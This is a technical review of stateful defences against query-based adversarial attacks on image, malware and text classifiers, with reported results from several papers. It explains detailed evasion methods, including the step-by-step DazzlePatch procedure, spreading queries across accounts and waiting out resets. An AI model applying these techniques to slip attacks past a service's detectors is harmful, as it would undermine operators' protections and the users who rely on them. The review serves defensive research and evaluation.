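| Threshold for the p-value | Attack sequences flagged | Harmless sequences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 52% | 0% |
| 0.020 | 98% | 1% |
| 0.025 | 100% | 2% |
| 0.050 | 100% | 5% |

The false positive rate closely follows the threshold, as expected if the harmless answers are independent. The second phase will therefore flag about 2.5% of the independent sequences that reach it, regardless of how many attacks there are.

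The test detects an attack's progress more readily than its probing queries. HopSkipJump draws its noise vectors independently, so the answers within one gradient estimate should show little serial correlation, but delta similarity is most regular there. The attack's binary searches and its steps between estimates change the probabilities in a more orderly way. The test and delta similarity could therefore complement each other.

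### Attacks and camera stills

In the clearest test of the complete detector, Lee and colleagues used sequences of 50 queries, 100 of each kind. The attack sequences came in equal numbers from Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, a variant of HopSkipJump that alters the picture's frequencies, Square Attack and SimBA. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged. "Tuned" means Lee and colleagues adjusted Blacklight's settings for the highest overall accuracy.

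| Sequences | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | Tuned Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Tuned Blacklight, ImageNet | Two-phase detector, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 | 53 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One picture with random noise | 97 | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blacklight could not avoid flagging the camera stills without missing about half of the attacks. The noisy copies are an especially useful test because delta similarity alone cannot distinguish them from HopSkipJump's probing.

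Images from other cameras may be harder to tell apart from an attack. If a car drives slowly towards a camera, the probability of "car" may rise from frame to frame, much as the probability of a wrong label rises during an attack. The result for camera stills comes from only 100 sequences on each dataset, so it is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 3%.

A second test mixed the first 50 queries of 20 attacks with 5,000 unrelated pictures and 2,000 camera stills. The two-phase detector found an average of 100% of the attack queries on both datasets, while Blacklight found 97% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet. Of the queries that the two-phase detector flagged, 0% were harmless on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, compared with 31% and 42% for Blacklight. Lee and colleagues call these figures false positive rates, although they define them as shares of the flagged queries.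 They also shuffled the stills, which removes any serial correlation the video may have had, so this test favours the second phase more than the test with successive stills does.

Lee and colleagues tested only the first phase against OARS. Neither HopSkipJump nor Boundary Attack succeeded on either dataset. In the same test, both attacks also failed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, so only the ImageNet result shows an advantage over Blacklight. OARS used noise of up to 13.7 brightness levels for HopSkipJump to avoid the new detector on CIFAR-10, about twice the 6.5 it used for Blacklight.

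The random rounding also sometimes made similar queries look different, so OARS's search settled on too little noise to escape detection.

None of the adaptive attacks in these experiments targeted the second phase. An attacker who knew about the Ljung–Box test could send the probes for an estimate in random order, or put extra variants of the picture between them to weaken the correlation.

An earlier method, Boundary Detection, also uses the model's probabilities, but checks each answer separately. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the method counts how often an account's queries receive nearly equal probabilities for the two most likely classes, meaning the queries lie close to the decision boundary. *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) explains that this is suspicious because a well-designed classifier is usually confident about ordinary pictures, whereas hard-label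 attackers have to query at the boundary.

Lee and colleagues object that the alarm may come too late, when the attacker is already close to success, and that the attacker can switch accounts. The timing objection applies better to soft-label attacks, which usually start far from the boundary. HopSkipJump reaches the boundary in its first binary search, typically long before the picture is close enough to the original.

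### Why discrete inputs need other clues

Subtracting one picture from another gives a meaningful change for every pixel, but this does not work for words or program features. A language model's vocabulary may list "film" as number 512 and "movie" as 9,040, but the difference between those numbers does not measure the difference in meaning. Inserting a word also shifts every word after it. Malware classifiers often describe a program by a list of ones and zeros that record whether it has certain features, such as a call to a particular system function. Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, point out that an attacker cannot change a call to CreateFile by 0.05, only replace it with another feature that does the same job.

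A detector could still subtract the lists of ones and zeros. If an attacker adds one set of features and then a different set, the two updates change different positions, so their cosine is 0. This value does not come from the random noise that produces GWAD's peaks at −0.5 and −0.707. An attacker who also removes some of the features just added can move the cosine almost anywhere between −1 and 0. A neural network could also convert words into lists of numbers that can be subtracted, but the angles would then depend on the network and the chosen words.

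### Malware: six indicators and a decision model

Attackers who want to disguise malware usually copy features from harmless programs until the classifier accepts the result, while keeping the parts that do the damage. They can add many features at once, so successive queries may differ greatly. MalProtect therefore combines six scores for each new query:

- how few features differ between the query and the most similar stored query;
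- how many active features it shares with a stored query, since the malicious core has to remain;
- how many active features it has, compared with the training data and, in a separate score, with recent queries;
- how badly an auto-encoder trained on legitimate programs reconstructs it, again with one score for each comparison.

The six scores go into a small neural network or a logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, which determines whether an attack is under way. If it detects one, the service answers "malware", as if that were the classifier's result. This hides the refusal from the attacker, who may conclude that the malware is not yet disguised well enough.

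Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on two collections of Android programs and one of Windows programs, using it to protect six classifiers. In the tests described here, the attacker had the classifier's training data but did not know its parameters. Without a stateful detector, the average share of malware that got past the classifiers peaked at 84%, 94% and 91% on the three collections. MalProtect reduced these figures to 13%, 5% and 6%, and needed about two to six queries to detect an attack.

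Three older kinds of detector adapted from other uses, including the 2019 detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner, did much worse. On average, they still let through between 19% and 71% of the malware, depending on the detector and the collection.

MalProtect's most influential score came from an auto-encoder that compares only the latest query with the training data. Little of the system's success therefore seems to come from comparing queries with one another. MalProtect is partly a detector of unusual programs, and it could in principle flag a disguised program that the attacker had built without any earlier queries.

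Rashid and Such also tested an attacker who knew exactly how MalProtect worked. This attacker added fewer features at a time and removed a share of them in every round, but got little or no more malware through. In some cases the success rate fell, probably because the attacker removed features that had helped fool the classifier. An attacker with complete knowledge could go further by computing the six scores for each candidate query and sending only the candidates that pass.

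### Stateful Query Analysis for malware and text

Stateful Query Analysis (SQA) stays closer to looking for similar queries. Esmaeili, Azmoodeh and colleagues developed it for malware on industrial devices in *IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting* (2022). One neural network encodes the queries so that similar ones lie close together, and a second classifies the sequence. They reported a detection rate of 93.1%. Feng and colleagues, who call this detector IIoT-SDA in their tests, largely defeated it with OARS.

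Maghsoudimehrabani, Azmoodeh and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to text in *Proactive Detection of Query-based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems*. Attacks on text classifiers also need many similar queries. The text version of SQA detected several such attacks at rates above 99.9%.

That figure is for known attacks and does not show how well SQA would detect an attacker who adapts to it. Rashid and Such classify the text version as a similarity detector that checks each account separately, so an obvious way to try to evade it is to spread the queries over several accounts. *RTD-Guard* (2026) describes a newer text detector that looks for finished adversarial texts instead of sequences. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) does use sequences, clustering requests to language models to catch attackers who divide a harmful task among several agents.

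## Did independent testing confirm the claims of robustness?

Ali and colleagues published their evaluation of GWAD, QPA and AdvQDet in June 2026, in the Findings of CVPR, a computer-vision conference. They confirmed that OARS largely fails against QPA and AdvQDet, but they evaded all three detectors by other means. GWAD did worst, rarely detecting an ordinary Square Attack, which Park and colleagues had not tested.

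Ali and colleagues write that all three detectors were claimed to hold OARS to a 0% success rate, which overstates two of the claims. Park and colleagues had reported a 5% success rate for OARS-Square against GWAD, and Li, Zhang and colleagues had reported an average of 4.08% against QPA.

### The protocol

Ali and colleagues recommend that every evaluation of a stateful detector include:

- a measurement of false alarms;
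- attacks with an ℓ∞ budget, under which robustness is usually harder to achieve than under ℓ2;
- random restarts, because a detector has to clear its memory from time to time and a patient attacker can then try again;
- several perturbation budgets;
- an adaptive attack designed to get past the detector.

They did not apply the whole list to every detector. They measured false alarms only for AdvQDet, and they report no restarts for GWAD.

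Ali and colleagues tested each detector in roughly the setting of its original paper. GWAD protected a CIFAR-10 classifier, attacked with 1,000 pictures. QPA and AdvQDet protected two different ImageNet classifiers, attacked with 200 pictures each. Because these settings differed, the results can't be used to rank the three detectors. All the attacks used soft labels. Each restart targeted only the pictures on which every earlier run had failed, so the success rate after 15 runs is the share of pictures on which at least one run succeeded.

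### GWAD against one square at a time

Ali and colleagues used the standard Square Attack, which tries one random patch at a time, with 8,000 queries per picture. They filled GWAD's window before the attack began, so GWAD could raise an alarm from the start. The supplement adds results for a window of 16 values.

| Result | Window 256, budget 0.01 | Window 256, budget 0.05 | Window 16, budget 0.01 | Window 16, budget 0.05 |
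|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 63.8% | 99.8% | 59.0% | 99.5% |
| Success within GWAD's own ℓ2 limit | 63.7% | 14.9% | 58.9% | 1.1% |
| Hit rate | 8.7% | 0.7% | 42.36% | 36.26% |

(The text of the paper gives 99.4% where its table has 99.8%.)

GWAD also fails by the standard of Park and colleagues, who limited the ℓ2 distance to a tenth of the picture's norm. Nearly every attack that succeeds at a budget of 0.01 stays within that limit. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.01 gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.55, while the limit for a mid-grey picture is about 2.8.

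The ℓ2 figures for the larger budget are less trustworthy. Square Attack changes almost every value by the full budget, regardless of what the detector does. At a budget of 0.05, this gives a distance of about 2.8, right at the limit, so whether a success counts depends on the picture's brightness. If both windows were tested on the same pictures, the share that counted should have stayed about the same, but it fell from 14.9% to 1.1%.

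With the shorter window, GWAD flagged almost five times as many queries at the 0.01 budget, but the attack's success rate fell by less than five percentage points. A refusal hinders this attacker little, because the attacker loses only one candidate patch and keeps the best picture found so far. Ali and colleagues report no run without a detector, so it is unclear how many of the failed attacks would have succeeded without GWAD.

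### Why GWAD misses one square but catches many

This may be partly because Square Attack is short. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, it needed an average of 17 queries to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. Ali and colleagues do not say what they filled GWAD's window with. If they used ordinary pictures, 17 attack queries would replace only a fifteenth of the 256 values, which would explain why the shorter window caught more.

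Long attacks also escaped detection. At the 0.01 budget, 36.2% of the pictures resisted all 8,000 queries, and in those runs the attack's own values filled the window almost the whole time. Even if every flag had come from those runs, GWAD would have flagged no more than about 24% of their queries, so it must classify the angles themselves as harmless.

Ali and colleagues do not explain why. The following explanation is an inference from the rules of the attack, and they did not measure the angles that would test it.

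As long as the candidates fail, the attacker sends x + s₁, x + s₂, x + s₃ and so on, where x is the best picture so far and each s is the change made by one patch. HopSkipJump's probing has the same form, but its peak at −0.5 is narrow because each probe uses thousands of independent random values. For each patch, Andriushchenko and colleagues randomly draw only a position and one sign for each colour channel. The changes therefore have a low effective dimension, especially while the patches are large.

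With the starting size that Ali and colleagues used, the first patches cover 29 by 29 pixels of a 32 by 32 picture. Their position hardly matters, so they differ mainly in which of eight combinations of signs they use. In any one channel, two such patches change nearly the same values half the time, so they are often far from perpendicular.

Later patches are smaller and rarely overlap, but they change different numbers of values, because the attack keeps almost every value at the upper or lower limit of the budget and a patch changes only values at the opposite limit from its own. If three successive patches change 10, 20 and 10 values, DS is −20/30, or −0.67. If they change 20, 10 and 20, it is −0.33. Whenever the attacker keeps a patch, the next update starts from the new picture, so DS is near 0.

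The result should be a broad scatter around −0.5 and 0, the centres of the simulated distributions that Park and colleagues used as harmless training data. Their training data included no Square Attacks.

Placing many squares at once makes the angles more regular, because a query with 150 squares depends on 450 random signs and the total number of changed values varies much less in proportion. The values of DS should then form a narrower peak, closer to HopSkipJump's. This fits Ali and colleagues' observation that GWAD detects the attack better with several squares than with one, although they give no figures.

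It also explains the 5% that Park and colleagues measured for OARS-Square. Feng and colleagues designed OARS-Square to search for the smallest number of squares that avoids refusals. When GWAD refuses a query, the attacker adds squares, which makes the angles more regular and further refusals more likely. The choice of norm probably does not explain the gap, because Feng and colleagues used the ℓ∞ version of Square Attack and Park and colleagues ran Feng and colleagues' code.

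### DazzlePatch: new surroundings for every query

QPA and AdvQDet compare images for similarity, so evading them requires a different method. Ali and colleagues devised DazzlePatch, which changes what surrounds the target image from query to query.

1. Cut a central patch out of the target picture. For ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the patch measures 160 by 160 or 170 by 170, a little over half of the area.
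2. Paste it into another photograph, the host, which has not appeared before in the same run.
3. Send the combined picture and read the probabilities. An ordinary attack, here Square Attack with many squares, alters the patch and keeps the changes that help. The attacker ignores the answers to flagged queries.
4. When the classifier makes a mistake, continue until it is more confident in the wrong class.
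5. Put the target's original borders back. The picture now differs from the original only inside the patch, by no more than the budget.

The hosts can differ from the target by any amount because the perturbation budget applies only to the finished example. Unlike query blinding, DazzlePatch leaves the part under attack undisguised.

The last step can undo the mistake, because the attacker optimised the patch in other surroundings. The extra confidence from step 4 provides a margin against this. In one run against AdvQDet, 21.0% of attacks succeeded with step 4 and 13.5% without it.

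A new host also changes the classifier's output, which makes it harder to tell whether a change to the patch helped. When attacking AdvQDet, Ali and colleagues therefore tested each version of the patch in three hosts and combined the results, so a run of 700 queries could test only about 233 versions.

The hosts have to be real photographs of reasonable quality. Ali and colleagues used 993 pictures labelled snowmobile or snowplough, whose backgrounds are more alike than those of random photographs. In a run of 900 queries, AdvQDet flagged 44.62% of the queries with these hosts, but 97.32% with enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures. With random noise around the patch, it flagged 99.57%, and only 5% of attacks succeeded. Its encoder seems to ignore meaningless borders and compare the centres.

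Ali and colleagues did not run DazzlePatch against GWAD, since a single square was enough to evade it. DazzlePatch would probably work too. Almost half of each DazzlePatch query comes from a new photograph, so differences between photographs would dominate the updates, as they do in harmless traffic.

### QPA: a few free answers after every reset

QPA connects similar queries in a graph and evaluates the graph as a whole. Ali and colleagues compared DazzlePatch with a Square Attack on the full image, using 150 squares for each.

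| Runs so far | Latest budget | Square Attack: success | Square Attack: hit rate | DazzlePatch: success | DazzlePatch: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 59.5% | 17.23% | 34.5% | 2.63% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 67.5% | 20.13% | 54.5% | 3.48% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 88.0% | 15.42% | 77.0% | 2.88% |
| 15 | 0.09 | 96.0% | 10.68% | 87.5% | 2.60% |

DazzlePatch succeeded less often but set off far fewer alarms.

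The later rows combine results from different budgets. DazzlePatch defeated 109 pictures at a budget of 0.05, another 45 at 0.07 and the last 21 at 0.09, for a total of 175. Progress at 0.05 had almost stopped by the fifth run, which added only one picture. The 54.5% figure at 0.05 is the best one to compare with the original tests, since Li, Zhang and colleagues used that budget for their own ℓ∞ attack. A budget of 0.09 allows changes of up to 23 brightness levels out of 255. Ali and colleagues point out that the objects remain easy to recognise, but a viewer may still notice the changes.

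Even the standard Square Attack, with one square, succeeded on 32.5% of the pictures in its first run and 41.5% after four restarts, although QPA flagged 98% of its queries. If the runs lasted 700 queries, about 13 queries in each went unflagged. That is close to QPA's minimum, since it does not classify graphs of fewer than 15 queries. QPA does not detect an attacker who succeeds within those few queries, and every reset allows the attacker another set of unflagged queries.

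With one run after each daily reset, the five runs at the original budget take less than a week and all 15 runs take about two weeks, far less than the 333 days that Li, Zhang and colleagues estimated.

Ali and colleagues attribute much of QPA's weakness to the norm, because Square Attack succeeded only 1% of the time with ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 and 1.0. But the ℓ2 attacker was allowed much smaller changes. Changing every value of an ImageNet picture by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 distance of 19.4, at least 19 times either budget. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the norm from that of the budget's size.

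The original claim that QPA resists OARS attacks held up better. Li, Zhang and colleagues had measured a 0% success rate for these attacks on ImageNet. In the independent test, OARS-Square succeeded on 4% of the pictures in one run and 7% after four restarts, and QPA flagged more than 92% of its queries.

Using many squares makes the queries less alike, which helps an attacker evade QPA, but it also seems to make the updates more regular, which helps GWAD detect the attack. Ali and colleagues did not test the two detectors together, so it remains open whether an attacker could find a number of squares that evades both.

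### AdvQDet and random resized cropping

AdvQDet was the hardest detector to defeat. OARS-Square failed against it in all five runs. In the first run, AdvQDet flagged all but the first three of 700 queries, and the attacker had used those three to choose the number of squares. The standard Square Attack succeeded on 4.5% of the pictures, each time with its first query, which no stateful detector can catch.

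The next table adds random resized cropping (RRC), a defence that crops each query to a random part and enlarges that part to full size. Both attacks used 170 squares. Hit rates are in brackets; Square Attack's hit rate was always 99.71%.

| Runs so far | Latest budget | Square Attack | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch against AdvQDet with RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 14.0% | 21.0% (40.55%) | 11.0% (55.90%) |
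| 5 | 0.05 | 23.0% | 34.5% (42.68%) | 20.0% (58.33%) |
| 10 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 39.0% (54.67%) | 21.5% (69.00%) |
| 16 | 0.07 | 31.0% | 54.0% (53.79%) | 35.0% (68.03%) |
| 22 | 0.09 | 49.0% | 75.5% (52.98%) | 49.0% (67.98%) |

The Square Attack column shows how much an attacker can achieve by luck. With only about two unflagged queries per run, the attacker had almost no chance to learn from the answers, but the attack still succeeded on 49% of the pictures within 22 runs. These successes mainly reflect how easily random squares fool the classifier, especially at the larger budgets. DazzlePatch's lead over Square Attack better measures what the disguise adds. After the first run, the lead was only seven percentage points, or 14 of 200 pictures, which could be chance. It grew to 14.5 points after ten runs at the original budget and 26.5 points at the end.

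The results may also depend on soft labels, because exact probabilities let an attacker recognise AdvQDet's repeated answers and ignore them. If the model returned only labels, the attacker could not tell repeated answers from new ones, and the repeated answers could mislead the search. Ali and colleagues suggest combining DazzlePatch with a hard-label attack but leave this to future work.

RRC often removes part of the host, so the repeated patch fills more of the picture and AdvQDet recognises it more easily. RRC lowered DazzlePatch's success rate from 39.0% to 21.5% after ten runs and from 75.5% to 49.0% after 22.

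An attacker can partly compensate. Ali and colleagues reduced the patch to 130 by 130 pixels, tried each version in 20 hosts and raised the limit to 5,000 queries. The success rate in a single run at a budget of 0.05 rose from 11% to 17%, and the hit rate fell to 16.87%. Even with seven times as many queries, this attack could test about 250 versions of the patch, hardly more than before.

The gain from RRC is promising, but Ali and colleagues tested it only with AdvQDet. They do not report how cropping affects the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures or whether it causes more false alarms.

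### False alarms on traffic signs

Ali and colleagues also measured how often a harmless picture collides with one from a different class, which the original tests of AdvQDet had left out. They used German traffic signs and both of AdvQDet's original similarity thresholds.

| Sign | False positives at 0.90 | False positives at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 20 | 100.00% | 33.33% |
| Speed limit 30 | 90.69% | 31.84% |
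| Speed limit 80 | 99.50% | 72.63% |
| Bump ahead | 76.66% | 40.00% |
| Turn right ahead | 68.09% | 6.66% |
| Pedestrian | 40.00% | 13.33% |
| Stop | 16.41% | 0.50% |

AdvQDet repeats a stored answer when a new query resembles an earlier one. Speed-limit signs differ only in their digits, so a driver-assistance system that sends a picture of a 30 sign could receive the answer for an 80 sign.

At the 0.90 threshold, the same happened to 97.47% of pictures of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, which collided with pictures of non-cancerous conditions. On ImageNet, with 50 pictures per class, the rate ranged from 6% for lemons to 58% for great white sharks. These rates do not give an overall false positive rate, because the classes were selected and several have close lookalikes. Ali and colleagues suggest that retraining AdvQDet's prompt tokens on such pictures might help.

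These false alarms strengthen the suspicion that AdvQDet's lead over Blacklight and PIHA owes something to an encoder that finds too many pictures alike.

### What account bans would change

In these experiments, an attacker whose query was flagged got no answer but kept the account. Some of the attacks would be much harder against a service that banned accounts. DazzlePatch's hit rate of 2.63% against QPA means about 18 flags in a run of 700 queries. Against AdvQDet, the first run would set off about 284 flags, or two in every five queries. If each flag led to a ban, the attacker would need hundreds of accounts for a single attempt at one picture.

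Banning flagged accounts would help less with GWAD. At the 0.05 budget, GWAD flagged about one query in 140. If the flags fell at random, an attack that needed 17 queries would have an 89% chance of finishing without being flagged. At 0.01, GWAD flagged about one query in 11, so a longer attack would probably get several accounts banned.

AdvQDet's false alarms limit this remedy, because a traffic-sign recognition service that banned accounts at the first flag would soon lock out most of its legitimate users.

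## What does it take to run such a detector on a live service?

An operator has to plan from laboratory figures, because the papers on Blacklight, QPA and AdvQDet report no commercial use, and Wang and colleagues leave industrial deployment to future work.

### Whose queries form the sequence?

Delta similarity compares three consecutive queries, so GWAD needs an attacker's queries in the order they were sent. A live service receives queries from many users mixed together. Suppose attacker A sends the four NES queries from the earlier two-value example, and ordinary user B sends three unrelated pictures between them.

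| Order | Sender | Query | DS in the mixed stream | DS in the sender's own stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (0.6, 0.6) | – | – |
| 2 | B | (0.9, 0.1) | – | – |
| 3 | A | (0.4, 0.4) | −0.88 | – |
| 4 | B | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.93 | – |
| 5 | A | (0.6, 0.4) | −0.97 | −0.71 |
| 6 | B | (0.5, 0.9) | −0.77 | −0.57 |
| 7 | A | (0.4, 0.6) | −0.87 | −0.71 |

The attack's value of −0.71 never appears in the mixed stream. With real pictures and weak noise, every A–B–A triplet would give almost exactly −1. GWAD might flag the resulting spike at −1, but it could not identify which of the two accounts was attacking.

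Keeping a separate window for each account makes the pattern visible again, but an attacker can open more accounts. Li and colleagues designed Blacklight assuming that attackers control many accounts, and Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that switching between them costs almost nothing.

An attacker who spreads queries over several accounts still produces a narrow peak in the angles, but benefits because each account's sequence is shorter. If an NES attacker alternates between two accounts, one sends x + εu₁, x + εu₂ and so on, while the other sends x − εu₁, x − εu₂ and so on. Both accounts produce values near −0.5 instead of −0.707. An attack of 5,000 queries never fills a window of 256 values if the attacker divides it evenly among 20 accounts. With a window of 16 values, the attacker would need 295 accounts to avoid filling it.

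Detectors that compare pictures can use one store for all users because they do not depend on the order of the queries. By grouping similar queries, GWAD+ lets a detector that compares angles do the same, but only while the attacker's queries stay similar enough to end up in one group. The detector in *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) also ignores accounts. The paper tests it with one attack at a time, so it is unclear how well it would separate several simultaneous attacks.

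### Storage and speed

Comparing raw images is far too slow for a live service. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet image with a million earlier ones. Blacklight instead compares fingerprints, each made of 50 codes of 32 bytes, so a million fingerprints take up about 1.6 GB. (The paper gives 160 bytes per fingerprint, but its total of 2 GB per million fits 1,600 bytes.) Searching 100,000 fingerprints took a few milliseconds, and the search time hardly grew as more were stored.

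AdvQDet stores 512 numbers per query. For a million users with 100 queries each, Wang and colleagues calculate that this takes 95 GB at half precision or 191 GB at full precision. They think a company of that size could handle the computation, but their speed test covered only a million stored queries, 1% of the total. At half precision, the search took 2.63 milliseconds on a graphics card, not counting the time to encode the picture.

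If search time grows in proportion to the store, searching all 100 million entries would take 0.26 seconds. If 100 million queries arrived in a day, the searches alone would keep about 300 such cards busy once the store was full. Processing queries in batches would reduce the number of cards needed, as would the approximate search tools that Wang and colleagues recommend. But an approximate search can miss a match, which gives an attacker another way to avoid a collision.

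QPA keeps only the 20 most suspicious graphs in memory and moves the rest to disk. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 1.86 milliseconds per query on CIFAR-10 and 14.51 on ImageNet, which made QPA 3 to 11 times faster than Blacklight. They attribute the speedup to keeping fewer queries in memory. Keeping fewer queries would make little difference if Blacklight's search time really didn't depend on how many it stores, so the version they tested probably lacked an efficient search.

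GWAD does not search a store of past queries. For each account, it keeps only the last two queries and 256 DS values, which take about 302 KB for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. A million accounts would need about 302 GB, more than AdvQDet's store, but the total does not grow as users send more queries. The operator would also be keeping users' actual pictures, a privacy problem that storing hashes or encodings reduces.

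### How long should the memory last?

Blacklight and QPA clear their stores every day. This limits false matches, since a harmless picture is more likely to match an earlier one as the store grows. It also lets Blacklight change its secret salt. Saving disk space matters less, because a year of Blacklight fingerprints at a million queries a day would fit into about 600 GB.

An attacker can stop at the first refusal and continue after the next reset. Li and colleagues simulated such attacks on CIFAR-10. The fastest, HopSkipJump, took 1,092 resets, or about three years.

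The 333-day estimate for QPA by Li, Zhang and colleagues uses the average length of all attacks, and attacks on handwritten digits account for more than half of the queries in that average. The table instead divides the length of each attack by the number of queries QPA needs to detect it. With one reset a day, this gives the delay in days, and the results are very different.

| Attack | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 (simulated) | QPA, CIFAR-10 (calculated) | QPA, ImageNet (calculated) |
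|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 11,471 | 37 | 809 |
| Boundary Attack | 2,285 | 30 | 348 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,092 | 65 | 748 |
| QEBA | – | 136 | 820 |
| Square Attack | – | 22 | 19 |
| SurFree | – | 4 | 35 |

(Boundary Attack had to produce a particular label in the Blacklight test but not in the QPA test.)

QPA resists OARS better than Blacklight does, but it answers more of a patient attacker's queries per day. The simulated HopSkipJump attacker got only about one query a day past Blacklight, while QPA usually needs 18 or more queries to detect an attack.

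Both estimates assume that the attacker runs an ordinary attack and simply waits for resets. An OARS attacker does not have to wait, because the queries avoid collisions. The wait is also shorter if the attack needs few queries. Square Attack averaged 17 queries on CIFAR-10 in the tests by Wang and colleagues, which would take less than three weeks at one answer a day.

The estimates are also for a single picture. An attacker who runs HopSkipJump on 1,000 different pictures at once still waits three years for the first results, but then has about 1,000 adversarial examples.

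GWAD does not need a daily reset, because old values drop out of its window only when new ones arrive. An attacker who sends five queries a day from one account still fills the window in 52 days. Sending queries slowly therefore helps the attacker little unless the operator deletes the windows of inactive accounts.

### What should follow an alarm?

The choice of response determines what an attacker can learn from an alarm and what happens to a harmless user who triggers one.

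| Response | What the attacker can learn | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the query | It was too close to an earlier query | The user gets no answer |
| Ban the account | The same, but only once per account | The user loses access |
| Return the stored answer | Nothing new about the classifier, though identical probabilities reveal the match | The answer is usually right |
| Return a wrong label | Possibly nothing, unless the attacker knows the right label | The answer is wrong |
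| Alter the scores but keep the label | The correct label | The confidence is misleading |

Li and colleagues chose to have Blacklight refuse the queries it detects, but point out that refusal stops an attack only if the detector catches most of the attack's queries. Wang and colleagues also consider limiting how many queries a user may send, but expect attackers to notice the limit.

With a shared store, the response can also affect other customers. Anyone whose picture the service refuses learns that someone recently sent a similar one, which could be a privacy problem for medical images or faces. If the service returns stored answers instead, an attacker could submit a slightly altered road sign that the classifier gets wrong, and the next user to send the original sign would receive that wrong answer.

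### When attacker and defender both adapt

An OARS attacker learns from refusals how far apart to space the queries, so an operator might return wrong labels instead of refusing. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested this with hard-label attacks. Their detector encodes each picture with a neural network and measures its distance from the last query flagged as part of an attack. If the distance is below a chosen radius, the service returns the second most likely class.

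The defender and the attacker both used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good decisions. The defender learned which radius to use for each query. The attacker learned to adjust settings such as the size of HopSkipJump's probes. Against stronger defences, it also learned how much to rotate or otherwise alter each picture.

The table gives attack success rates for HopSkipJump and for BAGS, a version of Boundary Attack that favours certain kinds of random step. An attack succeeded if it made a standard CIFAR-10 classifier output a particular wrong label within 5,000 queries.

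| Defence | Attack | BAGS | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 5% | 100% |
| None | Adaptive | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed radius | Ordinary | 0% | 7% |
| Fixed radius | Adaptive | 93% | 85% |
| Blacklight | Ordinary | 0% | 15% |
| Blacklight | OARS | 1% | 50% |
| Blacklight | Adaptive | 98% | 78% |
| Trained defender, no longer learning | Adaptive | 30% | 2% |
| Defender still learning, best result for the attacker | Adaptive | 5% | 23% |
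| Defender still learning, best result for the defender | Adaptive | 0% | 1% |

The adaptive attacks got past Blacklight even though it gave no refusals in these tests, so hiding refusals does not protect a fixed threshold. The results also show that a badly tuned attack can make a defence look stronger than it is, since the ordinary version of BAGS succeeded only 5% of the time with no defence.

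The trained defender did much better, though not in every case. On handwritten digits, adaptive BAGS succeeded 39% of the time against a defender that had stopped learning, and HopSkipJump succeeded 36% of the time against one that was still learning. An attack had to stay within an ℓ2 distance of 3 to count as successful, which is a generous limit for CIFAR-10. The limit of 5,000 queries applied to each attack separately, so it did not cover the many practice attacks from which the attacker learned.

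An operator would find it hard to keep training such a defender on live traffic. Training rewards the defender for catching attack queries and penalises it for misleading harmless users, so the operator needs to know which queries are attacks. Simulating attacks provides queries with known labels, but real attackers may behave differently.

Wrong labels can also help an attacker if they follow a fixed rule. Near the boundary between two classes, the second most likely class is usually the one on the other side, so an attacker who worked out that the service was always swapping the two labels could swap them back.

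### Altering the scores

Some defences change the returned probabilities and leave the label alone, without first deciding whether a query belongs to an attack. They matter for image services in particular, because commercial ones often return confidence scores for the most likely classes, as Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) note in *How stealthy is stealthy?*

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh et al., 2026) describes the Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), which is meant to send attackers in the wrong direction. For each query, GCD calculates how the scores would change with the input and which direction an attacker would infer from them. It then searches for altered probabilities that would lead the attacker to infer a different direction, and restores the top label if the search has changed it.

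GCD reduced the success rate of Square Attack on CIFAR-10 from 87.76% to 4.15% for the ℓ2 version and from 99.38% to 30.71% for the ℓ∞ version, with a limit of 1,000 queries per picture. GCD made the classifier about 15% slower. Its alteration is not random, so an attacker cannot average it away by repeating queries.

Javeri and colleagues also tested, on an ImageNet classifier, two attacks adapted to altered scores. The more successful one succeeded 30.12% of the time. The ordinary ℓ∞ Square Attack reached 33.83% on the same classifier, so neither adapted attack was the worst case for GCD.

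A longer attack might do better. During Square Attack on CIFAR-10, the direction suggested by the altered scores differed from the true one by only 25 to 28 degrees on average. A small enough step in any direction less than 90 degrees from the true one still helps the attacker.

This protection makes confidence scores less reliable for harmless users. On ImageNet, the changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, equivalent to moving 0.29 of the total probability between classes. That is enough to lower a confidence of 90% to 61%. A clinic that uses these scores to decide which uncertain cases to send to a doctor could not rely on them.

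An operator could limit this harm by altering scores only for queries that a detector flags, but the protection would then depend on the detector's hit rate. A random-search attacker compares two scores at a time, and in the analysis by Javeri and colleagues, the guaranteed chance of misleading that attacker shrinks with the square of the share of altered answers. GWAD's hit rate against the ordinary Square Attack is 8.7%, and the square of that is less than 1%.

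*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Luo and Guo, 2026) shows that adaptive attackers can bypass the best earlier defence of this kind that works without access to the model's parameters. The paper's replacement leaves attackers unsure whether a better score means a better adversarial example. In tests on ImageNet, it preserved more of the classifier's accuracy than earlier defences did, even when each defence faced the attack that worked best against it.

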